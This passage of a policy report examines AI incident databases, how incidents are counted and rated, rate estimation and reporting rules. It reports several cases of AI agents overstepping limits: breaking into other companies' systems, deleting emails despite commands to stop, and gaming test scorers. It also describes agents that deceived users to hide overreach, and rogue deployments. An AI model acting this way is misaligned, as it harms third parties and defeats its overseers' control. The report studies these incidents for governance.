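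MITRE's scheme shares anonymised incident records only with a trusted group. MITRE launched it in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). When someone submits an incident, MITRE considers their organisation for membership of the group. Outsiders see only ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies in ATLAS, but does not give the number of incidents that members have shared.

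### The Hugging Face break-in under different rules

Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the break-in at Hugging Face would be one incident, dated 11 July 2026, the day OpenAI's agents entered the production systems. OpenAI would be listed as the developer and deployer, and Hugging Face as the harmed party. Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's admission and the outside investigators' findings would all be reports attached to that incident. California's lawsuit would be a later stage of the same incident.

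An editor could add a second, linked incident for the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. The rules allow this if, for example, the smaller event has its own victim or consequence that people would want to look up.

The OECD's monitor starts with groups of news articles, so what it counts as one event depends on how the software groups them. The first stories did not name OpenAI, and those that did appeared five days later, so the software might treat them as one event or two. It would also need to match the event to a harm on the OECD's list, and "harm to property" seems the closest.

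The two collections also handle causes differently from the MIT tracker. The AI Incident Database has no separate field for the cause, so an editor would explain the AI's role in the description. The OECD's definition requires only that the AI's development, use or malfunction led to the harm. The MIT tracker requires labels for whether the harm was intentional and at what stage of the AI's life it arose. Intent is hard to label in this case because the agents meant to break in but OpenAI did not mean them to. The stage is also hard to label because most of the agents, but not all, ran on unreleased models.

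None of these labels would have captured the investigators' later finding that the agents were mainly trying to trick the test's scorer. A database entry written in July would have had the right date, victim and developer, but would have needed revising to include this finding.

### How far do reviewers agree?

Experts often disagree about how serious an incident was. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports a pilot study in which two reviewers independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each incident's severity for 10 types of harm.

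The study measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 1 and 3 count four times as heavily as ratings of 1 and 2. The reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, conventionally called "fair". Their agreement on the EU AI Act's risk levels was higher, at 0.56, or "moderate", but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 10 ratings.

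The MIT AI Risk Initiative also tested eight language models on the same incidents. With the original instructions, several matched the human level of agreement on severity, but four did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classification schemes in the study.

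This result is less impressive than it sounds. First, the researchers tuned the instructions on the same 10 incidents they used for the final comparison, so results might be worse on new ones. They plan to test this on a larger set. Second, the comparison favours the models, because the study measured the reviewers against each other but each model against the rating the reviewers agreed on after discussion. If one reviewer rates a harm 2, the other rates it 4, and they settle on 3, the reviewers were two points apart, but a model that answers 2 is only one point from the agreed rating.

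A model's ratings of the same incident can also vary between runs. Over three runs per incident, Opus 4.6 gave consistent ratings 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

The harder task for the human editors of the AI Incident Database is often deciding what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) points out that high-level definitions leave many details of this decision to whoever applies them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to consult the detailed rules when, for instance, the date is in dispute, sources disagree about who was responsible, or a similar event may already be in the database. A scam that sends 500 fake videos to 500 people could be one incident or 500. Under their rules, editors should generally record it as one, unless it is useful to record a particular victim, date or consequence separately.

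The collections also don't share a definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. More than a year later, Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that there were still no standards for AI incidents.

### What the entries leave out

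An entry in the AI Incident Database has fields for the developer, the deployer, the people harmed, the systems involved and a description of about 500 characters. It has no dedicated fields for the exact model version, the instructions the model received or the safeguards in place. An attached report may contain these details, but journalists and victims seldom have access to them. An engineer could therefore learn from the database that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but be unable to reproduce the fault.

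Often even the developer is unknown. If a lawyer files a brief with invented citations and does not name the tool, editors may not assume it was ChatGPT just because many lawyers use it. In Incident 1828, the most recent as of mid-November, agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff during tests by the company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

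MITRE's records are designed to hold more technical information. According to the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), useful details to share include the AI components affected, the attacker and how the incident was detected. The records follow an existing format for cybersecurity data, so security teams can read them with tools they already have. The format suits attacks by outsiders better than cases where an AI agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved.

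*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides for the May workshop at NIST, suggests linking incident reports to registers of AI systems. A register could record a system's purpose, inputs and techniques before anything went wrong. Someone investigating an incident involving a hiring tool could then compare what happened with what the tool was supposed to do, instead of relying on the details in the first news report.

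### General-purpose models and agents

The AI Incident Database contains many more incidents involving scams and deepfakes than incidents involving agents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images account for about half of the database's incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. The largest groups are scams and fraud (27) and political influence operations (25). The group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse has 11 incidents, and another 11 concern chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence.

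General-purpose models appear across these groups. At least 20 of the 148 titles name one, or a product built on one, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The number of incidents involving these models is probably higher, because many of the incidents with fake videos or false legal citations involve a tool that nobody has identified.

Very few of the 11 incidents in the group that includes agents are clear cases of an agent acting on its own. In at least six, a person seems to have directed or manipulated the system. In one of these, somebody used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. That would not be a control incident under the federal guidance, because an adversary gave the instruction. In a more likely control incident, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite her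 commands to stop.

These proportions partly reflect where editors chose to look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched for earlier cases. He also left several agent incidents from late July for the next roundup, so agent incidents probably made up a larger share of that roundup.

Public databases contain very few incidents from inside AI companies. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents arose before deployment. This is unsurprising, since the databases depend on public sources and outsiders rarely see what an unreleased model does. OpenAI's reports on misaligned models and agents cover some internal incidents, but only those involving its own models.

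### How regulators' records differ

The regulators' records overlap only partly with these databases. The European Commission holds OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but the public knows little about the report beyond its existence. A database editor can record the news coverage of the wiki without knowing what causes and remedies OpenAI gave the Commission.

However, a confidential report can be less detailed than the public record. A report to California can be only a few sentences long, and the public already knows far more than that about the Hugging Face break-in.

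McGregor notes that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale does not yet exist. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing security data, and to label the records as AI security incidents. H.R. 9333, a House bill introduced in June 2026, would define the incident terms and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

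Public and confidential records will also be hard to combine if nobody can match them. Suppose Cal OES's first anonymised summary, in 2027, mentions an agent that injured one person, and the AI Incident Database has an entry about an agent that burned a warehouse worker. Without a name, date or shared reference number, a reader could not tell whether both records describe the same incident.

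## How can incident records inform risk analysis?

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice use incident records to assess risks as well as to report harm. Measure 3.1 of the European Commission's safety chapter suggests that they analyse systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, by "reviewing and analysing historical incident data and incident databases".

The Code lists the use of incident records as one of eight example methods, alongside literature reviews and expert interviews, so a signatory could leave it out. Under other measures, however, signatories commit to considering serious incidents and near misses when they list the risks from a model, and again when they estimate how likely and severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a single word such as "moderate".

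An incident can also be a reason for a developer to reassess its whole safety framework or update its report on a model, even if the incident involved another company's similar model. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have obliged a rival with similar agents to review its own risk assessment.

Incident records can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed, supply the steps of a risk scenario, show whether a safeguard would have worked, and help estimate how often something goes wrong. One well-documented incident can be enough for any of the first three. Estimating a rate also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, which is much harder to get.

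### Finding failures nobody had listed

If one engine surges by itself, its maker knows that its engines can surge, however many have run without trouble. Anthropic learned something similar from its break-ins. In September 2026, it wrote that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. It has since made such an exercise a standard part of its pre-release tests.

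Researchers can look for such gaps by comparing the risks people anticipated with recorded incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that model developers mention with 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. It concludes that developers and researchers both miss some real-world harms. The incidents came from 4,406 media reports, so the comparison can't reveal harms that the media also missed. Researchers have also used the database in risk assessments for healthcare, cybersecurity and automated hiring, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025).

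### Building a scenario step by step

A risk scenario is a chain of steps from an ordinary situation to a harm. The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package provides most of the steps for such a scenario, from a mistaken internet connection to a break-in at a security company. An analyst can change one step and ask, for example, what would have happened if the package had stayed online for a week instead of about an hour.

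The analyst can also put a probability on each step. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm. The second probability depends on how much the system does without people. Suppose an agent takes a wrong action in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and its operator stops 95% of those actions in time. Harm then follows in 1 of 20,000 tasks (0.001 × 0.05). An agent that takes a wrong action in only 1 of 10,000 tasks causes harm just as often if its operator stops only half of those actions.

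A database that records only harm can't distinguish these two agents, although one needs better training and the other better supervision. The paper therefore recommends getting audit data from the organisations that use the systems, including logs of failures that somebody caught.

Developers can also recreate an incident as a test. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise like the ones in its break-ins and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

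These percentages measure only how often a model acts harmfully once the situation arises. If it arose in 1 of every 10,000 real runs, a model that acted harmfully 31% of the time would do so in about 3 of every 100,000 runs. Anthropic does not know how often the situation arises. It also warns that the percentages are probably too high, because the software running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way.

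Recreating an incident can also help test an explanation of it. Anthropic ran eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified version of the Hugging Face break-in, and none attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its training tests attacked the company in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that flawed training tests make such attacks more likely, though it doesn't prove that they caused the real one.

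### Checking whether a safeguard would have worked

A developer can check a safeguard by running it on the transcripts of an old incident. Anthropic did this with the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The filters that block hacking in its released products would have stopped all three, and the software that checks its coding agent's actions would have stopped two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's newer blocking tools stopped every case it disclosed in October.

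Three incidents are very few for testing a safeguard. If it stops all three, its true success rate could still be as low as 29%, based on a 95% confidence interval. If it stops two, the interval runs from 9% to 99%.

The test is also easier than real use. Engineers who build a tool after an incident will make sure it catches that incident, so a fairer test would use incidents they have not seen. Old transcripts also can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. When Anthropic's software blocks an action by its coding agent, the agent keeps running and can try something else. Failures in these tests are therefore more informative than successes, because a single miss proves that a gap exists.

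### From three incidents to a rate

Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000.

Chance could easily have produced one or six incidents instead of three. Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer incidents if the true average were 8.77 per 141,000 runs, and the same chance of seeing three or more if it were 0.62. These two averages, which differ by a factor of 14, are the limits of the 95% interval, which is about 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs.

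If the search had found no incidents, the estimated rate would be zero, but the true rate might not be. If each run has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. For 141,000 runs, the bound is about 2.1 per 100,000, the same rate that Anthropic's three incidents suggest, so a developer that found no incidents in that many runs couldn't rule out that rate.

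### Which incidents, and out of how many runs?

The count rose from three incidents to four when Anthropic found another. The total also depends on whether one counts incidents or runs, since the first three incidents involved six runs and all four involved seven.

Nobody can simply divide 4 by 141,000, because the fourth incident came from outside that set of runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. Software picked out 9.2 million of them that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The rate depends enormously on which of these figures one uses:

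| What one counts | Out of | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| 6 affected runs | 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 0.04 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |

The first rate is about 2,600 times the last, although both come from the same company's account of largely the same events. The model had little or no opportunity to attack anyone in many of the 481 million transcripts, so including them makes the rate look reassuringly small.

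The most relevant measure of exposure is probably the number of hacking tests with a live internet connection. If, hypothetically, only 600 of the 141,006 runs had one, the six break-ins would amount to 1% of those runs. Runs are also a rough unit because they vary in length. Those with break-ins each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gives a model far more opportunity to go wrong than a ten-minute test.

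The count also depends on how severe an event must be to qualify as an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four more kinds of behaviour, including the false police tip, which the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. Including them would raise the number of incidents even though the models' behaviour would be the same.

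### Runs that share a fault

The Poisson interval assumes that an incident in one run doesn't make an incident in another more likely, which was not true here. The four Opus 4.7 runs used the same test and attacked the same company, and the same outside partner had built the tests behind all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures.

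Suppose the 141,000 runs came from 1,410 test environments, with 100 runs in each, and that a faulty environment would produce an incident in every run. One run in an environment would then be as informative as all 100. If no incidents occurred, the developer would have 1,410 independent observations instead of 141,000, and the upper bound would be 3/1,410, or 213 per 100,000 runs, which is 100 times the bound from the simple calculation. Real environments are unlikely to be so uniform, so the right bound would lie between the two.

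A shared fault also makes the rate less useful for prediction. If the developer fixes the connection, the old rate is a poor guide to next year's tests. If the developer hires another partner that makes the same mistake in every environment, the next rate could be far higher.

### Incidents that nobody found

A search finds only some of the incidents in a set of records. To correct for this, an analyst divides the number found by the probability of finding each one. If a search finds three incidents and has a 75% chance of finding any given incident, the best estimate of the true number is 3/0.75, or 4. At 50%, the estimate is 6, and at 10% it is 30.

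The correction also applies when a search finds no incidents. Dividing by 0.5 leaves the estimate at zero but doubles the upper bound, from 2.1 to about 4.3 per 100,000 runs in the earlier example.

The detection probability is usually unknown, but a developer could measure it by planting 50 artificial incident transcripts among the real ones and counting how many the search finds. This method would work only if real incidents resembled the planted ones. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some reassurance, but the company already knew what those incidents looked like.

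Even without a detection probability, an analyst can sometimes work out how wrong the records could be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends bounds of a kind that the economist Manski developed. Suppose a database has 90 incidents, and 54 of them (60%) involve agents. If ten more incidents went unreported, between 54 and 64 of the 100 involved agents. If 90 went unreported, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The range widens quickly because it allows for every possibility from none of the missing incidents involving agents to all of them.

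A hidden difference between systems can also distort a comparison. Suppose agents that act without approval have twice the incident rate of agents that need it. Companies may be giving the unsupervised agents riskier jobs. The paper suggests testing such explanations with a measure called the E-value. For a ratio *RR*, the E-value is *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)), or about 3.4 when the ratio is 2. To explain the whole difference, risky jobs would need to be linked to both unsupervised use and incidents by a factor of at least 3.4. An analyst still has to judge whether links that strong are plausible.

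### Estimating the total from two lists

Analysts can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish are in the next catch.

Suppose one database has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear in both. The first database contains 12 of the second's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two databases have 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 would be missing from both. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small, and a standard interval for the total runs from about 65 to 129.

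The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident databases violate this assumption because they rely heavily on the same news. A break-in reported worldwide will probably be on both lists, while one covered by a single local paper may be on neither. If shared news raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimated total would fall to 50 even though the true number hadn't changed, and the analyst would conclude that only four incidents were missing from both lists.

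Lists that focus on different kinds of incident cause the opposite error. If one concentrates on deepfakes and the other on agents, they will share few incidents and the estimated total will be too high. No calculation with public lists can count incidents that had no chance of reaching either of them, such as undisclosed misbehaviour by an unreleased model.

Matching records of the same incident is another source of error. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 1,901 incidents. It first merged records that shared an article's web address or an AI Incident Database identifier, then used a language model to compare records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other. The model had to keep records separate when in doubt, because losing an incident through a wrong match is worse than leaving a duplicate.

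That is a sensible rule for a catalogue, but it would bias an estimate of the total upwards. If the analyst in the example missed three of the 12 true matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. Three false matches would instead lower it to 80. Another problem is that every match made by web address is a case where two lists used the same article. An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing a news-based list with a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as reports to a regulator, if the regulator allowed it.

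### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The AI Incident Database roughly doubled in size between January 2025 and November 2026. AI may have become more dangerous in that time, but people also used it far more. If a model causes 10 incidents in a million runs one year and 30 in six million the next, the number of incidents triples but the rate halves, from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 runs.

Incident databases usually don't include how many times a system was run. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts can't measure risk from these databases without knowing how common the systems are and what share of incidents people report. The exception they study in detail is self-driving cars. Manufacturers have to report incidents, so analysts can calculate a reliable rate per distance travelled.

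For other kinds of incident, Chen and colleagues borrow from public health, where officials have to act on incomplete data about diseases. They define six phases in the emergence of a type of incident and have a panel of experts use the available data to decide which phase it has reached. They found that experts on self-driving cars could reach useful decisions this way, and they also applied the method to deepfakes. The panel judges how a problem is developing and does not estimate the probability of harm.

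*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tries to estimate the harm and the exposure, and grades the evidence for each. The highest grade is for a single authoritative source. When none exists, the analyst combines partial sources. For fraud with cloned voices, for example, census figures might show that there are 10 million older people, and surveys might show that 20% of them had encountered such scams, which would put the exposure at 2 million people. If no public figures support even a rough estimate, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the evidence can't establish even the order of magnitude, the paper treats that as a valid finding.

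Press attention changes the number of reports as well. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the search in which Anthropic found its first three incidents. Those incidents had already happened, so a chart by date of publication would show a sudden rise in July caused by increased searching. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

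Better monitoring has the same effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. The company will probably find more incidents as a result, even if its models behave no worse. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, so any increase in reports that month would be weak evidence of greater danger.

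Some developers also publish more than others. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's documentation for its models and three from OpenAI. These counts are very weak evidence of whose models misbehave more often, because a company that published nothing would not appear in the public part of the list.

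Different people may count different things when they total incidents. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. His own tally, from company reports and other documented cases, was more than 80.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

Incident records are least informative about the worst outcomes. Suppose highly capable models have been in wide use for four years without a catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the rate is three catastrophes in four years, or 0.75 a year, so a record without catastrophes is compatible with an unacceptable risk.

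Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. After a trillion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is three per trillion, so if people have another trillion conversations next year, the bound still allows for up to three catastrophes.

Past use may also be a poor guide because the models keep changing. In the recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 acted harmfully more than twice as often as two newer models, so one model's rate would have been badly wrong for another. Newer models are also more capable, so even a rare failure could do more damage. The Code calls for signatories to leave a safety margin for such changes and, where data are lacking, to consider how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly the technology is advancing.

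Incident records can still inform the analysis of catastrophic risks. An unprecedented catastrophe may consist of steps that have already happened, such as an agent getting into another company's systems or a developer failing to notice for months. Records can show that each step is possible and sometimes how often it occurs. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is a less reliable way to estimate the chance of the whole catastrophe, because the steps may have a common cause. For example, a developer with poor monitoring is more likely both to let an agent escape and to fail to notice afterwards.

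### Do near misses predict disasters?

Near misses are attractive as evidence because they are more common than serious incidents and developers can learn from them before anyone is hurt. If a developer records one serious incident in a year, the 95% interval for its true yearly average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If it records 100 near misses, the interval runs from about 81 to 122. A fall to 60 near misses the next year would be too large to attribute to chance, whereas a fall from one serious incident to none would be almost no evidence that the true average had changed.

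Near-miss records also help to estimate the missing number of failures. An operator that logs every wrong action it stops can work out how often its agent fails and how often its safeguards work. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* notes that aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, while healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents.

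The objection to estimating risk from near misses is that nobody knows what fraction of them would turn into disasters, because no AI disaster has yet occurred from which to calculate it. With 100 near misses a year, a fraction of 1 in 100 would mean about one disaster a year, while 1 in 10,000 would mean about one a century.

Near misses and disasters may also have different causes. Suppose 95 of a developer's 100 near misses involve agents opening files they don't need, and five involve agents trying to copy themselves to outside servers. The developer fixes the problem with the files, and its near misses fall by 95%. If only the copying attempts could have led to a disaster, the risk of disaster has not changed.

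This is a strong objection to using a simple count of near misses as a safety score. It is weaker when analysts examine how close each event came to a particular disaster. METR did this for a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

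METR rated each of the 44 incidents on its list for how far the agent had gone beyond its task and how much it had done to hide this. The ratings depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from routine checks to an active human investigation. In 25 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it.

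METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. Some of the incidents came close to what that would have required. But the agents seemed far from able to keep such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down.

The list can't show how likely a rogue deployment is. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting cases after a quick review. Many of the public accounts gave little detail. Claude Opus 4.7 graded severity within each level, including for seven incidents from its own documentation. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

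## Which reporting rules produce candid reports and lessons?

Incident records contain only what companies notice and are willing to disclose, and candour can carry legal risk. Hoefer points out that a good report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Other industries have faced this problem for decades. Wei and Heim examine nine of them in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and find that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability.

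### Four older reporting systems

US pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, while NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who files within 10 days can also usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation, but not for a crime, an accident or a deliberate violation.

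The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, or about 42,000 a year since 1975. That number shows that people trust the system enough to use it, but not how many accidents the reports prevented. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the railway version was ineffective.

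AI developers may be more like the railways. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete hard, share little technical detail and have almost no trade unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. The aviation system also takes reports from individuals, while the AI laws mainly require them from companies. Pilots fear losing their licences, but AI engineers are more likely to fear their employers, and the employers to fear lawsuits, so each would need a different kind of protection.

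People may report very little when they don't have to. In 1986, before US hospitals had a duty to report problems with medical devices, Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1% of the device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report malfunctions, and one analysis estimates that they file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central device database. The mandate produces reports, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how many problems manufacturers leave out or never hear about.

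An AI developer has the same difficulty when other companies build products on its model. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI users behave similarly, most complaints will go to whoever runs the app.

In nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency collects incident reports from governments. A country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join, and its authorities can pass on only the lessons that might apply elsewhere. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that no one can measure how many this reporting has prevented, but a past accident shows what can happen when operators don't learn from an incident at another plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse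 reactor in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger and asked for clearer instructions to operators. No such instructions reached Three Mile Island before March 1979, when the same fault and the same mistake led to a partial meltdown there.

This lesson applies well to AI, because several developers train and test agents in similar ways and could repeat each other's failures. The system itself is a weaker fit, because governments license every reactor and know where it is, while anyone can copy an openly released model.

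Cybersecurity offers the best measurement of the four. Most US states require companies to notify people whose data has leaked, and some also require them to notify the state Attorney General. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that the second requirement reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

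States receive enough complaints for a 10% fall to be detectable. If AI developers had ten serious incidents a year, a 10% fall would be one incident, and nobody could distinguish it from chance. The study also measured deterrence rather than learning, and the two may conflict. Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records of an incident.

### Near misses, or only harm?

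The first of seven recommendations in Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI is to make reporting near misses mandatory. Near misses are common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. But AI has no widely adopted system for reporting them, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

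The main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, opposes broad reporting mandates. It argued in May 2026 that too many reports would obscure the ones that need action, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory ones.

Whether an agency would receive too many near-miss reports depends on how the rule defines a near miss. Suppose developers together have 10 serious incidents a year and 300 near misses for each incident. At two hours per report, reading the near-miss reports would take 6,000 hours a year, or three to four full-time staff, which an agency could afford. But if one developer ran 10 million agent tasks and its monitors flagged 1% of them, a rule that counted every alert would produce 100,000 reports from that developer alone. The rule should therefore count only things an agent did or nearly did,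 such as entering a system it had no permission to use, and not alerts alone.

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), would lower the threshold differently, by including model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also include events that are unexpected, demonstrate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal safety and security failures.

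"Unexpected" is a difficult word to use in a law, because a company can always say it expected an event. US carmakers exploited similar vagueness when regulators asked for documents about safety defects. They denied that there were defects or that the problems affected safety, and one manufacturer later recalled cars for a problem it had denied. The Frontier Model Forum has a good point when it asks for definitions that every company would apply in the same way.

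This is why Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have narrow rulemaking power. An agency could publish a specific list of reportable events, adding new kinds and removing those that everyone understands. Companies may reasonably worry that the list would only grow. A legislature could require the agency to justify each entry again after two years, and let companies combine minor events in one quarterly report.

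### Tests and internal use

Kara would extend mandatory reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where many of the agent incidents of 2026 began. Delaney writes in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that frontier developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them.

One objection to requiring companies to report every alarming test result is that developers test models partly to make them misbehave, so the company with the most thorough tests would file the most reports and look the most dangerous. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, who thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear punishment or a forced shutdown.

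A rule could reduce this problem by making reporting depend on whether the event stayed inside the test. If an agent attacks an invented bank on a sealed network, the developer would use the result in its own risk assessment without having to report it. The developer would report the event if the agent reached a real bank or disabled the monitoring around the test. A pending House bill would go further and require reports of dangerous capabilities within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

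For less urgent findings, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports. These take less time and, unlike reports due before a product launch, don't encourage a company to rush its assessment.

### Mandatory or voluntary?

Developers already share some information voluntarily. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. The forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), the details of how the agreement was being implemented and used were unclear.

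In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the consultant Neely (2026) argues that voluntary public reports can do much of a regulator's work. His example is the October incident in which Trajectory Labs' agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. Both organisations published detailed accounts, though neither was legally required to, and Epoch proposed standards that would have testers get consent first, monitor the test and report fully afterwards. Neely compares this to shipping and electrical safety, where insurers paid for inspections long before governments required them.

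He concedes that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. He also says they were disciplined because each knew the other would publish. But that pressure exists only when an outsider knows about the incident, and a mandate matters most for incidents that only the developer has seen.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that mandatory reports will be unreliable if the deadline is short and the form assumes that the company has already found the root cause. Finding it can be hard even for the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI suspected that combining them caused the problem. The EU's staged reporting largely avoids this difficulty because the first report doesn't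 have to identify a root cause.

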